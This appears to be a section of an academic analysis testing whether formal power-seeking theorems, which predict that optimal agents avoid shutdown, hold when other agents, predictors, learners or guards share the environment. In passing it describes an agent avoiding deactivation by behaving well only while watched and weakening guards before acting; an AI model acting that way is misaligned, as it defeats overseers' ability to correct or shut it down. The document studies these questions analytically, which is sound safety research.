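An agent facing tit-for-tat can work out the other player's memory from its own last move. It can't if the other player has secretly tossed a coin or has private information. The agent then sees s but not m, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only in part or through imperfect signals.

In the four-state game, suppose that the other player secretly tosses one fair coin at the outset. If it lands heads, the player always keeps, and if it lands tails, the player always switches. An agent that chooses room 1 has an even chance of staying there forever and an even chance of alternating between the rooms. Its long-run share of time in room 1 is

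1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4,

and its share in room 2 is 1/4. If the other player tossed a new coin at every step, the shares would be 1/2 and 1/2. Someone who pooled the records of many games would see the player keep half the time in both cases, so the overall frequency of each action isn't enough to identify the agent's problem.

The difference affects the choice at the start. Suppose the rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let γ approach 1. With a single toss, an agent that chooses the better room expects 3/4 of the higher reward plus 1/4 of the lower. Averaged over goals, this is 3/4 · 2/3 + 1/4 · 1/3 = 7/12. Because the reward for off is uniform, 7/12 is also the probability that staying on is better than off. With a new toss at each step, the probability is 1/2.

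Zhu and Lin study this distinction in general. They compare an opponent who draws one strategy at the start of a match and keeps it with an opponent who redraws from the same set at every step. If the game has one state and none of the strategies uses memory, the two opponents are equivalent, because average payoffs depend only on the probability of each action in each round. With several states or memory, they can give the agent different payoffs, because an early choice affects where the agent is later.

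To plan against a player whose memory is hidden, the agent needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible content of that memory. In the four-state game, the belief that the player is a keeper starts at 1/2 and becomes 0 or 1 after one step in a room. The agent has no choices left by then, so the belief doesn't affect its actions, but it would if the agent could leave the rooms.

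The belief changes more gradually if the other player is less consistent. Suppose a keeper keeps on 85% of steps and a switcher keeps on only 15%. If the agent gives probability β to the player being a keeper and then sees it keep, Bayes' rule changes β to

0.85β / (0.85β + 0.15(1 − β)).

If the belief starts at 0.5, seeing the player keep once raises it to 0.85, and seeing the player keep again raises it to about 0.97. Garrido-Merchán gets the same numbers for a sensor that reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85% of the time.

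The belief summarises everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the hidden part of the state. If we treat the visible state and the belief together as the state, we get an MDP with the same optimal values as the original problem. Garrido-Merchán credits the central result to a 1965 paper by Åström. The agent now fully observes its state, as the power-seeking theorems require. However, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the state space is generally infinite again.

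Zhu and Lin's result about memory doesn't hold here either. In the example with inconsistent players, the belief depends on how often the player has kept or switched since the start, which can't be recovered from the last K steps. Zhu and Lin show that a best response to an opponent drawn at random from several K-memory strategies may need more than any constant amount of memory, and that finding one amounts to solving a POMDP over an unlimited future. No algorithm can solve every POMDP of that kind exactly. The ones that arise here are a narrower class, because the opponent's type never changes during a match. Zhu and Lin acknowledge that it is only a conjecture that this class is just as hard.

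All this assumes that the agent knows how the others choose, given what they remember. If it has to infer this by modelling their reasoning, it may need beliefs about their beliefs, including their beliefs about the agent. Garrido-Merchán notes that this leads to an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, which generally has no finite summary.

### Players who predict the agent's policy

These memories, however complicated, record past events. Another player might instead respond to what the agent would do, perhaps after reading its source code or running a copy of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this as ordinary, because if an agent can think about the things around it, other reasoners in its surroundings should be able to think about the agent.

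Matching pennies shows why this is different. The agent and a predictor each show one side of a coin. The agent wins 1 if the sides differ and loses 1 if they match. The predictor knows the probabilities in the agent's policy but not how any random choice will turn out, and it picks its own side with the same probabilities. If the agent shows heads with probability p, the sides differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the agent's average payoff is

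4p(1 − p) − 1 = −(2p − 1)².

Any deterministic policy gets −1, because the predictor always matches it. An even mix gets 0 and is the only optimal policy, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

Adding past events to the state can't account for an opponent who predicts from the agent's policy. Before the first round, the record is empty whatever that policy is. Yet an agent that always shows heads is certain to lose, while one that randomises evenly and happens to show heads loses only half the time. The state and action are the same in both cases but the probabilities of winning differ, so no transition rule that depends only on the state and action can describe both. A longer record doesn't help, because two policies can produce the same record and still differ in what they would do next.

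Some environments respond to how an agent would behave in situations that never occur. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the agent on an altered history in which all its past rewards were zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it would have taken the same action on that history and −1 otherwise, so two agents that have seen and done exactly the same things could receive different rewards.

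*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) generalises MDPs to cover such cases by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the state and action. The model's name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility. Dominance favours taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and both together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Maximising expected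 utility appears to favour taking only the opaque box, because agents that do so usually find the million.

Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs. An agent that takes one box with probability p finds 10 in the opaque box with probability p, and the other box always contains 5. Its average payoff is therefore 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

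This is a problem for common learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each action under their current policy and shift towards the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such an algorithm converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that converges gets 5 rather than 10.

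Their version of matching pennies is called Death in Damascus. The agent tries to be in a different city from Death, who can predict its policy. The problem differs from matching pennies only in its payoffs, which are 10 and 0 rather than 1 and −1. The even mix is both optimal and ratifiable, but a learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't settle on this mix, because it never mixes evenly. Another type of learner chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and gradually reduces the randomness. In simulations of an asymmetric version of the problem, it reliably found the optimal mix as long as the randomness fell slowly enough.

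A problem with a predictor can sometimes still be written as an MDP. Bell and colleagues note that in many versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor guesses the agent's actual choice with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. With 90% accuracy and the payoffs above, taking one box earns 0.9 · 10 = 9 on average and taking both earns 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 15 = 6. Each action has its own fixed distribution of outcomes, so the problem can be written as an MDP.

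Bell and colleagues' main practical example is a self-driving car known to be cautious. Other drivers may cut it off more often because they expect it to give way. If they expect this because they have met the same type of car before, we can put the record of those meetings in an enlarged state. If they have read about how the manufacturer programmed the car, their behaviour can depend on its policy before it has driven anywhere. The researchers think most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, and that most of a car's surroundings respond only to what it actually does.

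We can still get an ordinary decision problem by treating the choice of a whole policy as one action. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work that took a similar approach, with learners that assign values directly to policies. In matching pennies, the agent would choose a number p between 0 and 1 and receive −(2p − 1)² on average. But this gives the agent infinitely many actions even in a game with two, and it no longer decides within the game whether to show heads or tails.

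## Do the theorems need an environment that stays the same over time and across goals?

An environment's transition rule can stay the same over time, so that pushing a door is as likely to open it tomorrow as today. It can also stay the same across goals, so that the door opens as easily for an agent that wants to leave as for one that wants to let somebody in. Turner and colleagues assume both, because they define an environment with a single transition rule that depends on neither time nor rewards. They describe their Pac-Man comparison as "Fixing the dynamics, as the reward function varies". The ghosts are in effect other players, and they chase Pac-Man in the same way whatever reward function we give him.

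Other agents can make the environment change over time or differ from one goal to another. Researchers have written far more about changes over time, but differences across goals are a bigger problem for the theorems.

### Players who learn at the same time

An independent learner is a program that uses a single-agent learning algorithm among other agents and treats them as part of the environment. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that this is sound as long as the others don't learn.

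If the other agents do learn, the agent's expected return can change even when the game and the agent's own policy stay the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out. In the four-state game, suppose the agent's goal gives 1 to room 1 and 0 to every other state, and the agent always chooses room 1. If the other player stops always keeping and instead decides by tossing a coin, the agent's long-run average reward falls from 1 to 1/2. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, adds that such changes come from a structured learning process, so the agent can't easily approximate them as random noise.

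An agent's return can stay steady while its environment changes. Garrido-Merchán describes two players with opposed interests who learn against each other for 2,000 steps. A measure of how far they are from equilibrium rises from 0.036 to 1.202, while the return stays at zero.

Garrido-Merchán lists three consequences for an independent learner. First, the solution of the Bellman equation changes as the other agents learn, so the learner's estimates may never converge, even with unlimited data. Second, stored experience goes out of date because it came from a combination of policies that no longer exists. Third, the learned values are averages over a changing set of opponents, so they aren't the values of any fixed game. A common remedy is to train with a "centralised critic", a value estimate that takes every agent's actions into account, but he says this solves only the third problem.

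The overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that independent learners converge in a few special settings. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that independent learners work well with large numbers of agents.

All of this concerns whether a learning algorithm finds a good policy, whereas the power-seeking theorems are about which policies are optimal, however the agent finds them. If other players learn, that is a problem for the theorems only if no single transition rule can describe what those players do.

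Non-stationary and non-Markovian environments need different fixes, though the surveys tend to treat them as the same problem. If the other player's policy depends only on the time, the transition probabilities change from step to step, but the agent can work them out if it knows the time. If the policy depends on what the player has experienced, two histories can end in the same state and leave the player with different policies, so the same action in that state has different consequences. Enlarging the state fixes this. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent et al., 2011) gives formal conditions under which the problem arises for a learner that doesn't communicate with the others. The analysis uses the idea of "divergent learning paths" and considers whether the learner can observe the effects of the others' actions.

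### Adding a clock to the state

Suppose the other player in the four-state game switches on odd-numbered steps and keeps on even-numbered ones. No transition rule on the four original states describes this player. If we add a clock that reads "odd" or "even", we get eight states and one unchanging rule. An agent that enters room 1 on step 1 is then in rooms 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on, spending half its time in each room.

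The same method works for any behaviour that repeats after a fixed number of steps. A clock with one reading for each stage of the cycle makes the problem finite and stationary again. Such behaviour can come from planning as well as habit. Garrido-Merchán cites work by Zinkevich and co-authors on games in which a standard planning method converges to a repeating cycle of policies instead of one policy for each player.

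Learning rarely repeats so exactly. When two players with opposed interests adjust their policies in infinitely small steps, some common learning rules make the policies circle the equilibrium forever. With steps of any realistic size, the same rules move the policies further and further away from it. The clock then never returns to an earlier reading, so it needs infinitely many readings, whereas Turner and colleagues assume finitely many states.

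This matters when γ approaches 1. Suppose the other player switches only after steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, making each stay in a room twice as long as the last. At the end of each stay, the agent has spent about two thirds of its time so far in its current room. By the end of the next stay, that share has fallen to about one third. The share never converges, so the agent lacks the long-run distribution that Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 require.

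For a fixed γ below 1, the difficulty is much smaller. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps carries less than a thousandth of the total weight, so a clock that stopped there would change little. We can also calculate the result in the four-state game for any timetable of keeping and switching. Suppose that, after discounting, an agent that enters a room spends a share w of its remaining time there and 1 − w in the other room. If w is less than 1/2, it can enter the room it likes less, so let w be the larger of the two shares. With independent uniform rewards, the better room is worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3, so the agent can expect

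w · 2/3 + (1 − w) · 1/3 = (1 + w)/3.

Because the reward for off is also uniform, this is the share of goals for which staying on is optimal, and it is always between 1/2 and 2/3. A timetable can lower that share, but it can't make shutting down optimal for most goals.

### Assuming that others change slowly

A simpler repair is to ignore the change because it is slow. How slow it has to be depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the transition probabilities drift by at most δ per step. After t steps they may be off by δt, and an error at any step can affect every later reward. Adding up these effects, the discounted average reward of any policy differs from its value under the original rule by at most

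δγ² / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, this is 81δ. With γ = 0.99, it is about 9,800δ.

For example, suppose the other player starts out always keeping, and its probability of switching rises by one in a million per step until it reaches 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.9 can treat this player as one that always keeps, because the error is less than 0.0001, and staying on is optimal for about 2/3 of goals. As γ approaches 1, the half-million steps before the probability reaches 1/2 stop mattering, and the share of goals for which staying on is optimal falls to 1/2.

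So the assumption suits Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, which hold at every discount rate, better than it suits the average-reward results, which Turner and colleagues use to argue that agents avoid shutdown. The opposite assumption, that the other agents eventually stop changing, suits the average-reward results better. If the other agents settle on the same policies whatever the agent does, the agent's long-run choices depend only on those policies, not on how the others reached them.

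### Players who know the agent's goal

A goal-aware player is one whose behaviour changes with the agent's reward function. One example is the adversary in the four-state game, who wants the agent to fail and so always moves it to the worse room.

For any single goal, the adversary follows a stationary, deterministic policy. Holding that policy fixed leaves an ordinary deterministic MDP, which satisfies every assumption of the theorems. Comparing goals causes a problem, however, because two goals that rank the rooms differently lead to different MDPs.

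As γ approaches 1, an agent that stays on gets the lower of the two room rewards. Staying on is therefore optimal only if off has the lowest of the three rewards, which happens for 1/3 of goals. The POWER of start is the average of the larger of two numbers, the reward for off and the lower room reward. Both are below x with probability

x · (1 − (1 − x)²) = 2x² − x³,

and the average of the larger is 1 − 2/3 + 1/4 = 7/12. (This stretches the definition of POWER a little, since it averages values from different MDPs.) In either room, POWER is only 1/3, the average of the lower of two uniform draws, compared with 1/2 in off. Shutting down is therefore optimal for most goals and is also the POWER-seeking action.

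The discount rate γ matters because an agent that enters the better room can collect that room's reward for one step before the adversary moves the agent. Staying on is optimal for 2/3 − γ/3 of goals, which is more than half for γ below 1/2 and approaches 1/3 as γ approaches 1.

Suppose we fix the adversary's policy at its response to a goal that favours room 1, then vary the agent's goal. An agent that stays on always ends up in room 2, so staying on is optimal for 1/2 of goals, and the POWER of start is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This agrees with Theorem 6.13, which requires only that staying on does at least as well as off. But half of all goals favour room 2, and the adversary would have responded to those differently.

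A goal-aware ally does the reverse and always takes the agent to the better room. Staying on is then optimal unless off has the highest of the three rewards. The figures for all these players, in the limit as γ approaches 1, are:

| Other player | Goals for which staying on is optimal | POWER at start | POWER in a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Goal-aware adversary | 1/3 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
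| Adversary frozen at one goal | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Goal-aware ally | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Ally frozen at one goal | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Freezing the adversary and the ally makes them indistinguishable, because each then sends the agent to one particular room regardless of the agent's goal. Freezing also overstates the agent's prospects against the adversary and understates them with the ally.

The adversary doesn't have to know the goal perfectly. Suppose it guesses once which room the agent prefers, is right with probability q, and then acts on that guess forever. An agent that stays on expects q times the lower room reward plus 1 − q times the higher one, so staying on is optimal for (2 − q)/3 of goals. This is less than half whenever the guess is better than chance.

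### Where the swap fails

We can write a goal as three numbers, the rewards of off, room 1 and room 2. Under (3, 2, 1), the adversary moves the agent to room 2, so off is better. The proof requires a partner goal that favours staying on. Exchanging the rewards of off and room 1 gives (2, 3, 1), which would favour room 1 if the other player always kept. But the adversary still moves the agent to room 2, so off is still better and the exchange doesn't give the partner that the proof requires.

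Exchanging the rewards of off and the worse room works better, but it doesn't give each goal that favours off its own partner, which the proof needs. The exchange turns (3, 2, 1) into (1, 2, 3), under which the agent ends up in room 1 with a reward of 2 and should stay on. But it also turns (2, 1, 3) into (1, 2, 3). Some sharing is unavoidable, because four of the six possible orders favour off and only two favour staying on.

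The pairing works in the other direction. If a goal favours staying on, swapping the reward for off with the reward for either room gives a goal that favours off, and the two swaps never give the same result. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the agent's choice is retargetable from staying on to shutting down by two swaps. Their stronger theorem implies that shutting down is at least as good as staying on for at least two thirds of the goals in every orbit. The same counting argument therefore favours shutdown when the other player opposes the agent's goal, although it favoured survival when that player ignored the goal.

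### What the proof requires of the menu

These failures suggest that the proof requires only that the same set of visit distributions be available for every goal, which is a much weaker condition than a stationary environment.

The appendix to "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" supports this reading. The argument for POWER rests on Lemma E.24, and the argument for optimality rests on Lemma E.28. Both lemmas are about arbitrary finite sets of vectors with one entry per state, and neither involves a transition rule, a policy or the passage of time. Turner and colleagues use the MDP elsewhere, to establish which vectors belong in the sets and what their best values mean. Any other process that gave the agent the same fixed set of vectors would support the same comparison.

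When γ is below 1, this argument also covers environments that change over time. If the other player follows a fixed schedule, each of the agent's policies still produces a visit distribution, and the schedule is the same for every goal. The lemmas assume finite sets, but the set of available visit distributions may be infinite because the agent may want a different rule at each step. The basic chain of inequalities still holds if we replace each maximum with a supremum. The additional claims about when the reverse relation fails would need a separate proof.

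A fixed menu also limits the agent's optimal values. If we average two goals' rewards in every state, each item on the menu is worth the average of its values under the two goals, so the optimal value for the averaged goal can't exceed the average of the two original optimal values. But if one goal gives a reward of 1 only in room 1 and another gives 1 only in room 2, the adversary holds the agent to a long-run average reward of 0 under each goal. Under the averaged goal, both rooms give 1/2, so the agent gets 1/2 wherever the adversary moves it, while a fixed menu of any size would allow at most 0.

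The ally passes the test. With its help, the agent gets the highest of the rewards for off, room 1 and room 2, just as it would if it could reach and stay in any of the three on its own. The transition rule changes with the goal, but the optimal values are the same as if the agent had a fixed set of options.

A fixed menu is therefore enough for the argument, but not required. Turner and Tadepalli's condition shows this because it depends only on how the agent's choice changes when the goal does. With the ally, swapping the rewards of off and room 1 turns any goal that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on, so their theorem still applies.

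### Players who react to the policy

Some players respond to the agent's policy without knowing its goal. They include the predictors in Newcomblike problems, whose behavior no transition rule on states and actions can describe. Let ρ(π) be the other players' response to the agent's policy π. Each policy, together with the response to it, produces a visit distribution, and the menu is the set of all these distributions. Since ρ doesn't depend on the reward function, neither does the menu. The agent has to choose its policy as a whole and allow for the response, but relabelling the goals doesn't change its options.

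In the four-state game, suppose that the other player reads the agent's policy, assumes that the agent prefers the room it plans to enter, and moves the agent to the other room. The agent can exploit this player, even though it looks like the adversary. An agent that wants room 1 enters room 2, and the other player moves it to room 1. As γ approaches 1, staying on is optimal for 2/3 of goals and the POWER of start is 3/4, the same as if the other player always kept the agent in the room it entered.

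A policy reader can do better by sending every agent to the same room, which reduces the first figure to 1/2. It can't reduce the figure further, because the average reward over uniform goals is 1/2 for any mixture of the two rooms it imposes on an agent that enters room 1. To reduce it to 1/3, the player needs information about the goal that the agent can't fake.

We can tell the two kinds of player apart by how they would treat two agents with the same policy but different goals. A player who reads an agent's source code to predict its actions treats the two agents alike, while one who reads the code to find the reward function and thwart it may treat them differently.

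Turner and colleagues imagine designers who plan to deactivate an agent if it begins to misbehave. They suggest that the plan might fail because average-optimal agents would generally prevent deactivation where they could. These designers react to the agent's policy, so they fit into a fixed menu, and the agent can avoid deactivation by behaving well for as long as necessary. If designers could inspect an agent's goal directly and deactivate the agent when they objected to that goal, the menu would depend on the goal. We could not then use the swap argument to determine what most goals favour until we specified which goals the designers object to.

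### Equilibrium and experience

The usual assumptions of game theory often produce goal-aware players. If the other player's reward is the negative of the agent's, its equilibrium policy in the four-state game is exactly the adversary's policy. If the two share the same reward, the ally's policy is an equilibrium. If the other player prefers room 2 whatever the agent's goal, it sends every agent there, and the figures are the same as for the frozen players.

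Even when the other players' rewards stay the same, their equilibrium policies can change with the agent's goal, because they are best responses to what an agent with that goal would do. Fixing the other players at an equilibrium therefore means either recalculating it for each goal, which changes the agent's set of options, or keeping the equilibrium for one goal, which leaves the players responding to that goal even when the agent has a different one. This problem disappears if the agent commits to a policy first and the others respond to it, provided that neither their rewards nor how they break ties depends on the agent's goal. Their response is then a fixed function of the agent's policy. Garrido-Merchán notes that a party able to commit in this way gets at least its equilibrium payoff.

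A player can also become goal-aware by learning, without being told the goal. Suppose the other player watches the agent choose a room in a short trial, concludes that the agent prefers that room, and afterwards always moves it to the other one. If the trial is part of the agent's decision problem, a patient agent chooses the room it likes less so that it spends the rest of time in the better one, and staying on is optimal for 2/3 of goals. If the trial is already over, and each agent chose the room it preferred because it didn't know what the choice was for, the player's memory reveals the goal and the figure is 1/3. If we hold the memory left by one agent fixed while we vary the goal, much as some experiments on POWER hold a simulated human's policy fixed, the figure is 1/2. The player follows the same learning rule in all three cases, but they differ in whether its experience comes before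 or after the agent's decision and whether that experience changes with the goal.

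## Do symmetries of the environment survive the presence of other agents?

The swap argument requires a menu of options that stays the same for every goal, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues look for these copies in the symmetries of an environment, such as similar rooms that an agent can move between. When the environment includes other agents, two rooms are similar only if the agents in them behave in similar ways.

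### When a symmetry carries over

A symmetry of an MDP or a game is a relabelling of its states and actions that leaves the transition rule unchanged. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the one-player example of CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Reflecting the scene and swapping the two pushes gives the same task.

In a game, let φ relabel the states, α the agent's actions and β the other player's actions. Together they form a symmetry if, for all states and actions,

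T(φs′ | φs, αa, βb) = T(s′ | s, a, b).

The other player's policy respects the symmetry if π(βb | φs) = π(b | s), meaning that the player does corresponding things in corresponding states. If both conditions hold, the induced MDP has the symmetry too:

T_π(φs′ | φs, αa) = Σ π(βb | φs) · T(φs′ | φs, αa, βb) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b) = T_π(s′ | s, a).

The first sum goes through the other player's actions in a different order, which doesn't change the total. The second step uses the two conditions. With several other players, b lists all their actions, and β can swap one player's action with another's. For example, two guards at opposite ends of a symmetrical hall respect its left-right reflection if they are equally strict.

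The result is only about transitions. Researchers who use symmetry to speed up learning usually require the rewards to match as well, as *ESP* (2023) does when it defines symmetry for cooperative games. The power-seeking theorems don't need this, because permuting the agent's rewards is part of their argument.

In the four-state game, exchanging the two rooms is a symmetry. If the other player always keeps, always switches or tosses a fair coin, the agent's MDP has the same symmetry, so the rooms remain interchangeable for the agent. If the other player prefers room 2 and sends every agent there, the agent's MDP loses the symmetry, even though the rules of the game still have it.

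Other players can also create symmetries. Exchanging the off state with room 1 isn't a symmetry of the game, because the other player can move the agent out of room 1 but not out of off. But if that player always keeps, it never moves the agent out of room 1, so the exchange is a symmetry of the induced MDP.

### Players who break the symmetry

Other players may not respect an environment's symmetry, because their rewards often aren't symmetric. People prefer some rooms to others, for example. *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance* (2024) reports an earlier result that the optimal policy of a Markov game respects the symmetry if both the transitions and the rewards are symmetric. Even then, there may be several equally good policies that don't individually respect the symmetry.

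Suppose two people meet in a corridor and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged but turns one convention into the other. If each person chose a side at random, the symmetry would be preserved, but they would collide half the time. If everyone else keeps left, a newcomer faces an asymmetric environment, although nothing in the building or in anyone's preferences favours the left.

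*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes a training rule, Other-Play, that deals with such conventions. It scores a policy by how well it does with a partner whose policy has been relabelled by a randomly chosen symmetry of the game. In the corridor, a policy of keeping left would succeed only half the time. The rule is useful only because good policies can break the symmetries of their game.

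*Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) proves that if a program chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and those estimates respect a symmetry, then its policy does too. This depends on how the program breaks ties. If it always takes the first of the tied actions on its list, it can favour one side even though both have the same estimated value.

### Copies need less symmetry, but an exact match

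A full symmetry that exchanges two options can't show that one is better than the other for most goals. It pairs each goal that favours the first with one that favours the second, and vice versa, so equal numbers of goals favour each. The inequality in the theorems comes from options left over after the others are matched, like the second room in the four-state game.

This weakens the requirement on other players in one respect. For the options on the right to contain a copy of those on the left, every state the agent can reach on the left needs a counterpart on the right where the other players act correspondingly. The other players can do anything in the remaining states on the right, as long as the agent can avoid those states. The proof above then works for the matched states alone.

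The requirement is strict because relabelling can reorder the entries of a visit distribution but can't change their values. An option where the agent spends 90% of its time in one state therefore can't be matched with an option where it spends 80% in one state and 20% in another.

Turner and colleagues expect Theorem 6.13 to apply more widely than their first two propositions because many environments consist of repeated parts. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run options divide into three similar sets. But they note that "irregular stochasticity" can prevent even these sets from matching, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work. People are an obvious source of such irregularity. If someone in the third room occasionally switches the robot off, that room's set of options no longer exactly matches the other two.

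Temporary interference is less of a problem for Theorem 6.13, because interference matters there only if it affects where the agent ends up. If a guard on one side detains the agent for an hour and a guard on the other side detains it for a minute, but both always let it go, the long-run distributions still match.

### Two guards

A second constructed example has five states: start, off, one room on the left and two on the right. The agent chooses a room from start. Each side has a guard, who either lets the agent pass or catches it and sends it to off. Off and the rooms are permanent, and the agent can't choose off directly.

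If both guards catch the agent 10% of the time, going left leaves it in the left room with probability 0.9 and switched off with probability 0.1. The probabilities are the same for whichever right room it chooses. Swapping the left room with one of the right rooms therefore turns the left option into one of the right options, and the theorem applies.

Ten goals give a reward of 1 to two of the five states and 0 to the others, and together they form an orbit. Right wins for the five goals that reward at least one right room but not the left room. Left wins for the two that reward the left room and either start or off. The other three are ties.

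If the right guard instead catches the agent 20% of the time, no exact copy exists, because no relabelling turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 80% and 20%. Yet six goals favour right and four favour left, because the three that were tied no longer are. The goal that rewards start and off now favours right, since the right guard is more likely to send the agent to off. The two goals that each reward the left room and one right room now favour left, where the agent is more likely to get past the guard.

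If the right guard always catches the agent, going right leads to the off state. Going left is then better exactly when the left room has a higher reward than the off state. This is true for half of all goals that give the states different rewards, so going right no longer has an advantage.

| Right guard catches | Exact copy? | Right wins, left wins, ties | Share of uniform goals for which right is best |
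|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 5, 2, 3 | 2/3 |
| 20% | No | 6, 4, 0 | 35/54, or about 65% |
| 100% | No | 3, 3, 4 | 1/2 |

The last column again assumes independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. Let c be the right guard's catch rate, at least 0.1, and M the higher of the two right-hand rewards. Going right is better if

(1 − c) · M + c · r(off) > 0.9 · r(left room) + 0.1 · r(off).

If we move the r(off) terms to the left side of the inequality and divide by 0.9, the left side becomes a weighted average of M and r(off), and the right side becomes r(left room). Because r(left room) is uniform, the probability that going right is better equals the mean of that weighted average, which is 2/3 − (c − 0.1)/5.4. Without an exact copy, the advantage of going right therefore shrinks gradually as the right guard gets stricter, and disappears only when that guard catches everyone.

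### How far a near-copy goes

The "most goals" claim requires that at least as many goals favour right as left in every orbit, and a slight mismatch can break this. In one example, the right guard is at 20% and a goal gives three states a reward of 1, one state 0.9 and one state 0. The goal's orbit has 20 members. The four that give 0 to off all favour left, and the four that give 0 to the left room all favour right. Of the remaining twelve, five favour left, three favour right and four are ties. In total, nine favour left and seven favour right, so the requirement fails.

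The same problem arises even if the right guard is only slightly stricter than the left one, because replacing 0.9 with a number close enough to 1 gives the same count. So without an exact match, the conclusion for every orbit can be false.

But left wins this orbit on very small differences. None of its nine wins is by more than 0.1 in long-run average reward, while right wins four of its seven by about 0.9. A weaker version of the theorem ignores narrow wins. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1, and that after relabelling, every option in the smaller set A differs from some option in the larger set B in at most a share ε of the agent's time. Then each replacement of an option by its near-copy costs at most ε in average reward. If a goal r favours A by more than 2ε,

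best(B, φr) ≥ best(A, r) − ε > best(B, r) + ε ≥ best(A, φr).

So the swapped goal favours B. Every orbit therefore has at least as many goals that favour B as goals that favour A by more than 2ε. This is the original argument with a margin for error, and setting ε to 0 gives the original result.

For guards who catch 10% and 20%, ε is 0.1, so the bound covers preferences larger than 0.2. It covers none once the right guard catches 60% or more, because 2ε is then at least 1 and no preference can be larger than 1. The weaker result is less useful when more goals favour one side only slightly. With uniform rewards, few goals do, so a small difference between the guards hardly changes the share that favour right. A designer could produce many such goals by giving nearly equal rewards to most outcomes.

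### Why people guard the places with most options

Small random differences in people's behaviour might roughly cancel out across a large environment. Differences in guarding are less likely to, because people don't place guards at random. A bank puts more locks on the vault than on the waiting room, and a company restricts the accounts that can change everything else. If access to money, equipment or passwords gives an agent many options, other people also have the most reason to block that access.

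The two-sided example shows how this can happen without anyone knowing the agent's goal. Suppose a single guard can watch only one side at a time and wants to catch as many agents as possible. Agents have independent uniform goals and know how often the guard watches each side. If the guard divides its time equally, 2/3 of agents go right, so it should watch the right more. If it spends three quarters of its time there, 5/9 of agents still go right, so it should watch the right even more. This stops only when the guard always watches the right, at which point half the agents go each way, and those that go right are the ones that rank off above the left room.

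This guard's policy is stationary and the same for every goal, so the agent has the same options whatever its goal. But the guard goes to the right side because it has more options, and this removes the right side's copy of the left side's options.

Guards can also reverse the advantage. If the left had two rooms and no guard, and the guard on the right caught everyone, going left would be optimal for 2/3 of uniform goals, however many rooms were on the right. The theorem would then apply again, in favour of the left. It applies to the options that remain after other people have acted, which may be quite different from those on a map of the building.

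This argument against power-seeking has limits. Guards are expensive and make mistakes, and the weaker theorem suggests that small differences in their strictness will not matter much. An agent may also be able to weaken the guards before it chooses a side. A model with fixed catch rates leaves out this option, which a fuller game would include.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that environments can contain the copies the theorems need. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) instead challenge what follows from counting permuted goals. Both papers simplify the model so that each action leads to one definite next state, so it cannot represent guards who catch the agent some of the time.

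The 2024 paper distinguishes two readings of a claim about most goals. On the internal reading, the claim is about how a particular agent will behave. What the agent would do under a permuted goal makes no difference to that, because it acts on its own goal or on its own uncertainty about that goal. On the external reading, the claim is that the designers or the training environment could easily have been different enough to permute the agent's rewards. Thorstad calls the theorems designer-neutral because they assume almost nothing about the people who choose those rewards, and he argues that the external reading needs a separate argument about how limited those people are.

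The 2026 paper builds on this to argue that permuting goals is "motivationally inert". Its example is an agent at the eight-state fork that prefers to shut down because it values the dead end at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. By Turner and Tadepalli's bound, avoiding the dead end is at least as good in the long run for three quarters of the permutations of this goal. Thorstad denies that this makes the agent lucky to want shutdown. He compares it to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping comes first in only 6 of the 24 permutations of those values. Adding more crimes would lower that share without making him any more likely to commit one.

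Defenders of the theorems can concede much of this, as Turner and colleagues do when they allow that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. On this view, the theorems show which mistakes would lead to power-seeking, but not how likely those mistakes are.

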